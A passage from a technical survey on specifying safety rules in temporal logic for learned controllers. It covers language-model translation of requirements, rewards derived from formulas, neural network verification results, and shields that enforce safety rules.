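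A formula can pass these tests and still be unenforceable. The rule G(level = 50) is not contradictory, because water may leave the tank as fast as it enters, but no controller can guarantee this because it cannot control the outflow. Showing that some controller can enforce a formula also requires a model of the environment, and Alshiekh and colleagues use one to compute the tank's shield.

Designers can combine formulas with ∧, as in the four parts of the tank formula. That formula refers only to the level and the valve, so they can reuse it for a retrained or hand-written controller. However, a controller trained for one formula usually needs retraining for another. Hashimoto and colleagues address this by training a neural network on many different formulas, with the formula itself as an input alongside the present and past states.

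People can also review a written formula, but experiments suggest they do this badly. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people the rules of a simple capture-the-flag game and a series of STL formulas. For each formula, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average. When a formula allowed losing plans, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, though the correlation was weak.

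The task resembles a safety reviewer's job of noticing the dangerous runs that a formula still allows. This is harder than explaining what a formula requires, so the result does not show that participants misread the symbols. But people do sometimes misread formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who already knew LTL. According to Siu and colleagues, its participants sometimes overlooked an "always" or "eventually", or added one by accident. They were better at translating formulas into English than the reverse. A verification tool cannot detect these mistakes because it works with the formula as written.

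### Rules that are hard to write as formulas

The braking rule follows the advice in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* to specify the whole car instead of the part that recognises objects. In the emergency brake that Seshia and colleagues describe, a neural network recognises obstacles in camera images and passes the result to the controller. A formula for the network would have to define, in terms of pixel values, exactly which images contain a pedestrian. The braking rule refers only to physical distance, which has a precise meaning whether or not the network detects the pedestrian.

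In a simulator, a program can compute the braking rule's score from the true distance. Applying the rule on the road is harder because the car has only its sensors' estimate of that distance, and a supervisor that relies on the same network will miss any pedestrian the network misses. The rule also applies to the whole car and does not specify how accurate the network has to be. Seshia and colleagues have derived conditions on the network's inputs from rules of this kind, but they say these conditions only indicate where to search for failures and are not a specification of the network.

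One alternative is to specify how often perception must be right. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) does this for an aircraft that combines conventional and learned sensors. One requirement is that a runway detector's estimate equals the true value for ten time steps with probability above 0.99. The formula doesn't define "the true value", so engineers need test data with known answers to check the requirement.

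Another approach defines a proposition by example. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained image encoder, a network that turns each camera image into a list of numbers so that similar scenes get similar lists. The designer supplies reference pictures, and the proposition holds when the current image is close enough to one of them. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper must never hold the object, and the reference pictures show the object not grasped. Over four steps, the distance to the nearest reference picture rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and then 0.427, which exceeds the threshold of 0.409. The monitor raises an alarm at that last step, when the gripper closes on the object.

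This makes the constraint only partly explicit. The word "always" is explicit in the formula, but what counts as "not grasped" depends on the pictures, the encoder and the threshold. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that closeness between the encoder's outputs may not match the intended distinction, and they set the threshold using example data.

LTL cannot express some other rules because each formula is evaluated on one trace at a time. Yin and colleagues give the example of a robot that must always be able to reach a safe region but need not go there. A single trace shows only what the robot did, so this rule needs a *branching-time* logic, which can refer to alternative futures. LTL also cannot express the requirement that a network treat two nearly identical images alike, since checking it means comparing two runs.

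### Translating rules from plain language

Most safety rules start as sentences, and few of the people who write them know temporal logic. Language models can now do much of the translation. One instruction in the work of Schön and colleagues tells a robot that each visit to street 5 puts parking lot 2 off limits until the robot has got to house 4. As a formula, this is

G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)).

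They tested two large models and their own much smaller translator, which builds the formula by choosing from fixed options and can run on a robot. They counted a translation as correct if it was equivalent to the reference formula, and checked this with the Spot software.

| Test material | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
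| Sentences with deeply nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a rover in a mine | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Even the best model got about one formula in eleven wrong on the errands and one in four on the nested formulas. Short, regular sentences are easier. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports 94.5% to 96.7% accuracy on three academic test sets of that kind with GPT-4o, a much older model.

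Sentences from real software projects contain traps that such tests often lack. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 of them, five times each, and judged the 450 results by hand. The models ranged from 63% to 83% correct on the first attempt. The most common error, leaving out part of the requirement, occurred in 32 cases. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system broke the rule.

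One requirement allowed manual override except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. A typical wrong answer had the form

G((selected ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override_permitted),

where "selected" refers to a control mode. This requires the system to permit the override when neither condition holds, but does not forbid it when one does. During EMCON the left side is false, which makes the whole implication true whatever the system permits. Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct.

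STL adds numbers, which give a model more chances to make mistakes. To translate "within half an hour" and "10,000 ft", it has to produce 1,800 seconds and 3,048 metres. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to call a calculator and a unit converter for such steps. People checked 100 of its translations from English and accepted 53%, the same share as for Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger model. Strict automatic comparison had given Claude Opus 4.7 only 26% on the English test set, because it also rejects correct formulas written in a different form. Part of the difference between published error rates therefore comes from how the translations are scored.

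Tests for contradiction and triviality catch few of these mistakes. In Quansah and Bonnah's system, 86% of the translations were neither contradictory nor trivial, but only 28% matched the meaning of the reference formula, so more than half passed both tests with the wrong meaning. Someone still has to compare the formula with the original sentence, and Siu and colleagues found that people were weakest at rejecting faulty formulas.

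Comparing two independent translations can narrow the designer's task. If they differ in meaning, the equivalence test can supply a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. For the override rule, the trace could show the system permitting the override during EMCON. The designer then only has to decide whether to allow that trace.

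## Training on a formula and checking the trained controller

A designer can use a written formula without building a supervisor. A program can turn the formula into a reward, so that traces that satisfy it score better in training. After training, another program can try to prove that the controller satisfies the formula.

### Rewards from a robustness score

The robustness score of signal temporal logic is a number, so the designer can use it as the learner's reward at the end of each run. In the emergency-brake example, the run with margins of 7, 4, 1 and 2 metres receives a reward of 1. A run in which the moving car gets as close as 1 metre to an obstacle receives −4. A pass-or-fail reward would be the same whether the car missed the limit by 10 centimetres or by 4 metres, so a learner that failed every run would get no information about how to improve.

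A run's score depends on its worst moment, which the current state does not record. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, handles this with a *task monitor*, an automaton with a few numerical registers. In one example, a register stores the smallest distance to an obstacle so far, and the monitor assigns a reward to the run's final state.

A controller can have a high average score and still break the rule often. For example, one policy might score 1 in every run and never break the rule, while another scores 10 in 90% of runs and −5 in the other 10%, when it breaks the rule. The second policy averages 8.5, so maximising the expected score selects it over the first. Capping the score at 1 reverses the choice in this case, because the second policy's average falls to 0.4.

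### Rewards from an automaton

According to Jothimurugan, most methods for learning from formulas translate the formula into an automaton, run it alongside the MDP, attach rewards to its transitions, and apply an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to the combined states. A *reward machine* is an automaton of this kind, with a separate reward function for each of its states.

For the tank's valve rule, the machine could use the states O1 to O3 and C1 to C3 from the earlier table. It would give the usual reward for saving energy and subtract 100 when the automaton enters its error state. The controller can then learn that closing the valve leads to the penalty in O2 but not in O3.

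For formulas with a liveness part, Hasanbeig and colleagues' method, *logically constrained reinforcement learning*, uses a *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton. This automaton may have a choice of transitions early on, but later its current state and input determine the next state. The learner receives a fixed reward whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state, and no reward otherwise.

### When the highest reward breaks the rule

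The policy that maximizes rewards like these may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives two small counterexamples to an earlier method. That method used a *Rabin automaton*, which pairs sets of good transitions with sets of bad ones and accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, good transitions recur for ever and the bad ones eventually stop. The method computed a separate reward for each pair.

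In one counterexample, a robot starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid. The formula requires that it never enter the opposite corner and that it eventually settle in either of the other two. The action "go" moves the robot along the row with probability p and along the column otherwise, while "rest" keeps it where it is. Going once and then resting always satisfies the formula.

The automaton has one pair for each permitted corner, so each reward function gives a reward for settling in only one of them. If the robot lands in the other permitted corner, it moves again to look for the reward and may enter the forbidden corner. With p = 1/2, it satisfies the formula in only two thirds of runs, whichever pair the designer chooses.

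The other counterexample has a simpler automaton, but its reward depends on how often the robot reaches green cells. The robot must avoid blue cells for ever and keep returning to green ones. One action guarantees this. Another can fail, but it reaches green cells more often if it succeeds, and it has the higher average reward when p exceeds 1/2. The frequency of the visits should not matter, because the formula requires only that they continue for ever.

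Discounting causes trouble even for a plain safety rule. Consider a reward of 1 for every second before the tank first overflows, with γ = 0.99, and two policies:

- Policy C never overflows in the first 1,000 seconds and always overflows after that. Its expected return is about 99.996.
- Policy D overflows in the first second with probability 1% and otherwise never does. Its expected return is 99.

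The learner chooses C, which breaks the rule in every run, over D, which keeps it in 99% of runs. Raising γ to 0.9999 makes the learner choose D, because the return is then about 9,900 for D and about 952 for C. But the learner would still choose wrongly if a policy delayed the overflow for long enough. Jothimurugan proves that for any reward machine and discount factor, some transition probabilities make the policy with the highest reward the wrong one.

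*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) cites Hahn and colleagues for the claim that reward engineering cannot capture temporal-logic constraints in general. For safety formulas, the claim holds for discounted rewards but not for long-run averages. Jothimurugan shows that if a reward machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards, the long-run average equals the probability of satisfying the formula. But for "the valve opens infinitely often", no single machine of this kind works in every environment.

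Hahn and colleagues propose fixing this by ending the run with a small probability 1 − ζ each time a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton makes an accepting transition. The learner receives a reward only when a run ends this way, so a policy that makes accepting transitions forever is certain to receive the reward. They prove that if ζ is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works. Otherwise, as Jothimurugan points out, the required value depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

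Even where any ζ should work, a poor choice can mislead a learner with limited data. In one experiment, the first of two options passed through many accepting transitions and then no more, while the second satisfied the formula. With a low ζ, the learner still rated both options equally after 20,000 training episodes, and the policy that mixed them satisfied the formula half the time. With a higher ζ, the learner chose the second option.

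### How much experience is enough

A reward that matches the formula does not determine how long the learner must train. The usual standard is a *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the learner must produce a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of training steps allowed can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

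In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show why most temporal formulas fail this standard. Their example has a starting state g, a harmless state h and a forbidden state q. In g, one action leads to h with probability p and the other leads to q with probability p; otherwise the system stays in g. The rule is "never reach q", but the learner does not know which action is which.

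Always taking the right action is certain to satisfy the rule, and always taking the wrong one is certain to violate it eventually. If p is one in a million, a learner that takes 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of leaving g. In the other 99% of cases, it can only guess. More steps would help at this value of p, but any fixed number of steps is useless if p is small enough.

Yang and colleagues prove that a formula in linear temporal logic has a PAC guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trace satisfies it. "The tank is full within ten minutes" and "the tank does not overflow in the first 600 seconds" both meet this condition. "The tank never overflows" does not, even though it is a safety property, because no finite number of steps can show that it will hold forever.

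A time limit helps because an event too rare for the learner to detect is also unlikely to happen before the limit. If q is forbidden only for the first 600 steps and p is one in a million, even the wrong action has at most a 0.0006 probability of breaking the rule.

Alur and colleagues published a similar but weaker theorem at about the same time. Jothimurugan, who wrote the thesis under Alur's supervision, proves that no PAC algorithm exists even for safety formulas alone. The thesis also shows that a close estimate of the environment may be of little use. It describes two environments whose transition probabilities differ by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the best policy for one is certain to break the safety rule in the other.

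There are ways round these results, each with a cost:

- **Assume something about the environment.** If the learner knows that p is at least 0.001, trying one action 10,000 times reveals where it leads with a probability above 99.99%. Engineers can sometimes justify such a bound for a simulator, but it is harder to justify for rare faults in a real machine.
- **Change the objective.** *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves a PAC guarantee for a discounted substitute for temporal logic. But the substitute matches the original formula exactly only in the limit as its discount factors approach 1, so the guarantee covers a slightly different rule.
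- **Give up the finite-sample guarantee.** *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) works with long-run averages instead of discounted sums. Yang and colleagues note that learning from average rewards has no such guarantee either, unless one assumes more about the environment.

The theorems concern the worst-case environment, so a learner may still do well in an ordinary one. Hahn and colleagues tested their method on 21 small problems with up to 122 states. A *model checker*, a program that computes exact probabilities from a full description of the environment, confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the learner had found.

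None of these methods prevents violations during training, because the learner still has to try actions to find out what they do. In the example with states h and q, a learner with no prior information is as likely to reach q as h the first time it leaves g. Yang and colleagues also assume that the learner can reset to the starting state at any time, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible after an accident.

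### Proving what a network outputs

Training on a formula produces a controller that probably satisfies it. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that the trained network has a given property, or to find a *counterexample*, an input for which the property fails. The most common kind of property is an *input-output property*, which holds if every input in a set P produces an output in a set Q.

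The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 neural networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. For one property, P contains the inputs in which the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and Q contains the outputs in which "clear of conflict", the advisory that no turn is needed, does not have the lowest score.

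P contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time cannot prove the property. Verifiers instead calculate with whole ranges of values. For example, a toy network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and has two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Both neurons use *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The verifier must prove that the output, a + b, never exceeds 1.5.

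Neurons a and b each range from 0 to 1, so adding their ranges gives an output between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows a and b to equal 1 at the same time, although no single x can make both positive. The verifier therefore splits the input range at zero. When x is negative, a is zero, and when x is positive, b is zero, so the output is at most 1 in either case. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

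This is called *branch and bound*. The amount of computation depends on how many times the verifier has to split. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, each either on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable cases. Good verifiers avoid nearly all of them by computing tighter bounds that account for how neurons depend on each other.

### Sizes and solve times in 2026

An annual competition tests what these methods can verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks in the 2025 edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tool α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it determined whether a network had a given property in 3,164 of the 3,373 main queries.

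ACAS Xu has 186 verification queries. Originally, these took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took between about 1 and 6 seconds on each of the first 55 queries, not counting startup time.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on ACAS Xu, three other benchmarks related to control, and two image classifiers for comparison. The time limits are averages per query.

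| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | about 30 seconds | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 seconds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing from camera images | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes | 59 | 1 | 0 |
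| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a property is to verify. The VGGNet-16 queries concern only whether small changes to an image, sometimes to a single pixel, can alter its classification, so the set P is small. The queries about safety certificates must cover a whole bounded state space. Two well-ranked tools, PyRAT and NNV, proved none of the quadrotor properties, although that benchmark has the fewest parameters in the table.

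The taxiing benchmark has only four inputs because its designers replaced the camera with a second neural network. This network generates an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This avoids defining in pixels what a taxiway looks like, but a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it would not cover a real camera image with a shadow that the generator never produces.

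Verifiers also make mistakes. Across the main benchmarks, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result, NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum gave 58. Vibecheck, which came second overall, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses a limited number of digits, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic can fail in practice. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

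### Proofs about the controller and the plant together

An input-output property of ACAS Xu concerns the network's advice at a single moment. Proving the property does not prove that the aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how they move and what the network advises next. Engineers call the system under control the *plant*. The controller and plant together form a *closed loop*, because each affects what the other does next.

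One way to prove that a closed loop is safe is to verify an input-output property of the network that implies safety. For the car heading towards a cliff, the property is that in every state of the control-invariant set W, the network chooses an action that keeps the car in W. If a verifier proves this, the earlier induction applies to the network without a supervisor, for any number of steps.

Finding W is difficult. A short formula describes it for the car, but for most machines nobody knows one, and Jothimurugan writes that methods of this kind work only when a suitable property is available. One option is to train a second network that marks the safe states. The competition's safety certificates are networks of this kind, and its queries are used to check whether the marked states satisfy the constraint and whether the controller always keeps the system within them.

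*Reachability analysis* does not need W. It starts from a set of possible initial states and repeats four steps:

1. Compute a range that contains every action the network might choose for a state in the present set.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the plant might reach next.
3. Enclose that set in a simple shape, such as a box, so that the calculation stays manageable.
4. Stop if the shape touches an unsafe state. Otherwise, repeat from the new shape.

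If no shape contains an unsafe state within the chosen number of steps, the closed loop is safe for that long. This method is called *over-approximation* because each shape may include states that the system can never reach. It can make a safe controller look unsafe, but not the reverse.

The overestimate from a crude analysis with ranges grows from step to step. For example, a robot in a corridor starts within 1 metre of the centre line and corrects half of its offset at each step, so its offset x becomes x − 0.5x. The robot is within 0.5 metres of the centre line after one step and within a millimetre after ten. The crude analysis uses one range for x, from −1 to 1, and another for the correction, from −0.5 to 0.5. Adding the two ranges places the robot only within 1.5 metres of the centre line after the first step.

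Because the analysis no longer tracks how the correction depends on the offset, it includes the case where a robot on the far left steers further left. The computed range grows by half at every step, to about 3.4 metres after three steps and 5.1 after four. If the walls are 5 metres from the centre line, the analysis can prove safety for only three steps, although the real robot is never in danger.

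Better shapes, such as the *zonotopes* and *star sets* used by the verification tools CORA and NNV, preserve such connections. They can represent the fact that the correction is always half the offset, which would make the analysis exact in this example. But real networks and plants are not linear, so each step still adds some error, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the error but multiplies the computation. Jothimurugan says the main drawback of these techniques is that they scale poorly to long horizons.

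In the thesis, Jothimurugan therefore divides the task of driving a car round a track, training a separate controller for each type of segment, such as a straight or a particular turn, and verifying each controller separately. If each proof shows that the car leaves its segment in a state from which the next proof starts, the proofs cover any track built from those segments, and errors accumulate only over the length of one segment.

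A proof also holds only for the model of the plant it uses. In the quadrotor benchmark, that model is itself a neural network, trained to imitate a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. The 68 proofs apply to the real machine only if the network imitates it closely enough, which needs a separate argument.

### Proofs and retraining

Because a proof of this kind applies to the controller itself, nothing has to check the controller's actions during operation. The guarantee therefore needs no extra computing time on the machine and no backup controller.

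But the proof applies only to the weights that were checked. Retraining changes the weights, and even a small change can move an output across the boundary of Q, so the network has to be verified again. This is easy for networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, where each query takes a few seconds. It is much harder for a controller that keeps learning while in use, because every update would need a new proof before the machine could use it. The latest version of NNV can analyse networks whose weights vary within a given range, so a proof could still hold after a slight adjustment.

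## Shields: supervisors computed from a formula

A program computes a shield from the safety formula and a model of the environment, without examining the controller. The shield therefore remains valid when the controller's weights change, unlike a proof about a trained network.

### From factory supervisors to shields

The idea comes from control engineering in the 1980s. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham describe systems that change through abrupt events at irregular times, such as computer operating systems and complex industrial processes. In their theory, a supervisor can prevent *controllable* events but not *uncontrollable* ones, and it cannot make any event happen.

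Suppose machine 1 puts finished parts into a tray with room for one part, and machine 2 takes them out. The supervisor can stop machine 1 from starting, but cannot stop it from finishing once it has started. If machine 1 starts while the tray is full, machine 2 may empty the tray in time, or machine 1 may finish first and overflow the tray. The supervisor therefore has to keep machine 1 from starting while the tray is full, even though this rules out some runs in which the tray would not have overflowed.

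Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, state the problem in terms of *languages*, which are sets of event sequences. The legal language contains every sequence that obeys the rule. A language is controllable if no uncontrollable event can take the system out of it. To determine whether a supervisor exists, they find the largest controllable language inside the legal one. A supervisor built from this language prevents only the events it must prevent to enforce the rule.

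Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced shields for computer hardware. A chip design may be too complex to verify, so they compute a small extra circuit that watches the design's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output within the same time step. Their example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road, with three rules:

- The two roads never have green lights together.
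- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

A shield for the first two rules needs only three logic gates and no memory. The third rule requires the shield to remember which road had the green light. In one test, the design contained a rare bug that switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield turned both lights red for one step and then let the highway's light turn green.

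After such a correction, the shield cannot determine which permitted output the design should have produced, so it tracks all the possibilities until later outputs resolve the uncertainty. It may change the design's outputs for at most k steps in a row. If the design makes another mistake during those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its changes.

### Computing the tank's shield

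The traffic-light shield makes no assumptions about its inputs, so an emergency vehicle may arrive at any step. This would not work for the water tank. If the level could jump from 50 litres to 100 in a second, no valve setting would be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add a model of the environment. Their construction has five steps:

1. Translate the formula into a safety automaton, like the one that counts how long the valve has kept its setting.
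2. Write a cautious model of the environment, one that allows too much rather than too little, as a second automaton. For the tank, up to 2 litres a second enter through an open valve and up to 1 litre leaves.
3. Combine the two automata into a game between the environment and the controller. In each round, the environment chooses the next observation, within the limits of the model, and the controller then chooses an action. The controller loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state.
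4. Find the *winning region*, the set of game states from which the controller can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does.
5. In each winning state, permit exactly the actions that lead to another winning state.

The winning region is a control-invariant set, like the set W for the car near the cliff, but here a program finds it. The program starts with all the states in which no rule has been broken. It removes every state in which some move by the environment leaves the controller without a good action, and repeats this on the remaining states until a pass removes nothing.

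The tank's game has 602 states. That number fits six valve states combined with 100 water levels, plus one state for errors and one for behaviour that the model excludes. The names O1 to O3 and C1 to C3 again show how many seconds the valve has been open or closed, with 3 meaning three or more. With levels in whole litres, the first passes near the top of the tank go as follows:

- In O1 or O2 at 98 litres, the valve has to stay open for another second, which could bring the level to 100. The program removes these states.
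- In O1 at 96 litres, another second could lead to O2 at 98 litres, which is no longer available. The program removes this state too.
- In C3 at 94 litres, opening the valve could lead to O1 at 96 litres. Keeping it closed is still safe, so the state stays in the winning region but loses the action "open".

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. An open valve adds 6 litres in three seconds, at 2 litres a second, which would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, or from 94 to 100. A closed valve stays closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can leave, so the shield permits closing it only at 4 litres or more. Alshiekh and colleagues report both limits, and the rest of the table follows from the same rules.

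| Valve so far | Level (litres) | Permitted in the next second |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 | Open |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 2–93 | Open or closed |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 94–99 | Closed |
| Closed for 1 or 2 seconds | Any winning level | Closed |
| Open for 1 or 2 seconds | Any winning level | Open |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1–3 | Open |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 4–97 | Open or closed |
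| Open for 3 seconds or more | 98–99 | Closed |

The controller can save energy wherever the table allows more than one action. The shield works without information about the heater's energy use.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

In Alshiekh and colleagues' terms, a *preemptive* shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions, and a *post-posed* shield corrects the controller's choice. Krasowski and colleagues call these two methods action masking and action replacement.

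A preemptive shield needs a controller that can choose from a list of actions that changes at every step, while a post-posed shield works with any controller, including one that is already trained and can't be modified. With a post-posed shield, the controller needs no input indicating that it has a shield.

The basic post-posed shield uses a fixed replacement for each situation, which may have little to do with the controller's goal. If a car's controller chooses to steer slightly left and only that direction is unsafe, the shield may turn the car hard right. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the controller rank several actions. The shield then takes the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes its own only if all the ranked actions are unsafe.

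### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first, *correctness*, means that no run with the shield breaks the formula and the shield always has an action to permit. This follows from the earlier induction, with the winning region as the set W.

Besides the conditions of that induction, the proof requires the shield's observations to be correct. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the controller wins the game automatically, so the shield is no longer required to protect the tank. If the pipe delivered 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could add 9 litres and make the tank overflow.

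The second result, *minimal interference*, is that the shield forbids an action only when safety requires it. Suppose it forbids action a after some run. Alshiekh and colleagues construct another environment that fits the model and the run so far but chooses at random among all the moves the model allows. The shield forbade a because some sequence of these moves leads to a violation whatever the controller does afterwards. A violation of a safety property takes finitely many steps, so this sequence has a positive probability in the constructed environment. A shield that permitted a would therefore not be safe in every environment that fits the model.

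This result is weaker than its name suggests, because an action the shield forbids may be harmless in the real environment. If the tank's inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 95 litres is safe, since the level reaches at most 99.5 litres after three seconds. The shield still forbids it, because the model allows for an inflow of 2 litres a second. A more precise model would let the shield permit more actions, but someone would have to justify the lower inflow limit.

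The shield also doesn't account for how likely a violation is, so it treats an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an overflow the same as one that always causes an overflow. Probabilistic shields, by contrast, allow a small probability of harm.

### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of simulated task. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a larger grid, it had to avoid another moving robot. The first shield took 2 seconds to compute and the second took 0.6 seconds, both from exact models of the grids.

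The driving task used a much cruder model. A car had to circle a block without hitting the walls, and the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car with a shield never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations and left the learner's score about the same. The learner saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on sensors.

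The tank's shield took less than a second to compute. Learners found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but they found it sooner with it. The experiments used small problems with models known to be correct, so they showed that the construction worked as designed but did not test how hard it is to get a sound model of a real machine. Alshiekh and colleagues name that difficulty as the main downside of the method.

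### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any supervisor that only watches a run and intervenes. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied the simplest kind, a monitor that observes a program's steps and halts the program when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and the access controls of operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has three limitations:

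- It sees one run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares different possible runs. A rule that a program's output must reveal nothing about a secret is of this kind, since it depends on what the output would have been with another secret.
- It cannot count on the future. If the run so far is unacceptable unless something good happens later, the monitor has to reject it now, because the program might stop before the good thing happens.
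- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Schneider proved that every rule a monitor can enforce within these limits is a safety property. In one example, a shop takes payment for a service. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else between taking the payment and providing the service, but it cannot make the shop provide the service, because the shop can simply do nothing.

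Some safety properties cannot be enforced either. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but halting the program cannot enforce it because time keeps passing. Halting would work if the limit were ten program steps. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the passing of time is an uncontrollable event, and so is water leaving the tank. A tank's supervisor therefore cannot wait until the level reaches zero to halt the controller.

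Monitors that can edit a run can enforce more properties than monitors that can only halt it. Bloem and colleagues cite Ligatti and colleagues' *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton could hold back the shop's request for payment until the shop has provided the service, and then release it. Every completed payment then comes with a service, which a monitor that only halts the shop cannot guarantee.

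Schneider wrote that replacing a bad step with an acceptable one is not materially different from halting. This is compatible with the extra power of edit automata, which comes from storing steps and releasing them later. A supervisor for a machine usually cannot do this, because a command such as braking may be useless if it is delayed. Bloem and colleagues note that a shield must produce an output at every step, without delay and without knowing what comes next.

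Shields usually handle "eventually" by adding a deadline, which turns the liveness property into a safety property. Bloem and colleagues did this for common formulas. For "p happens eventually" with a deadline of 256 steps, the automaton had 259 states and the program took 33 seconds to compute the shield.

### How the cost grows

Solving a safety game takes time roughly proportional to the number of its states and transitions. The game combines every state of the formula's automaton with every state of the model, so each quantity added to the model multiplies the game's size. One tank has 600 combinations of valve state and level. Two tanks that share a supply pipe have 360,000, and five have about 78 trillion.

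Finer time steps also make the game larger. If the tank's controller acted ten times a second, the valve rule would need 60 automaton states instead of six. The model would need about 1,000 levels, since the water could move by a tenth of a litre per step. The game would then have about 60,000 states for a single tank.

The length of a formula matters because it affects the size of the automaton. In the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but the valve rule's automaton grows only in proportion to the number of seconds it counts. Combining rules with "and" can multiply the sizes of their automata.

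The 2015 method can also be slow to compute a shield, because the shield follows every permitted output that the design might have intended. The shield may have to track any subset of the automaton's states, and Bloem and colleagues prove a time bound that is exponential in the number of states. With rules for a circuit that shares a data bus, their program took 0.1 seconds for an automaton with 12 states and three outputs, and about four minutes for one with 18 states and four outputs. It ran for more than an hour without finishing on another automaton with 12 states but seven outputs. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues continue from the action that the machine carried out, so they don't have to track these subsets.

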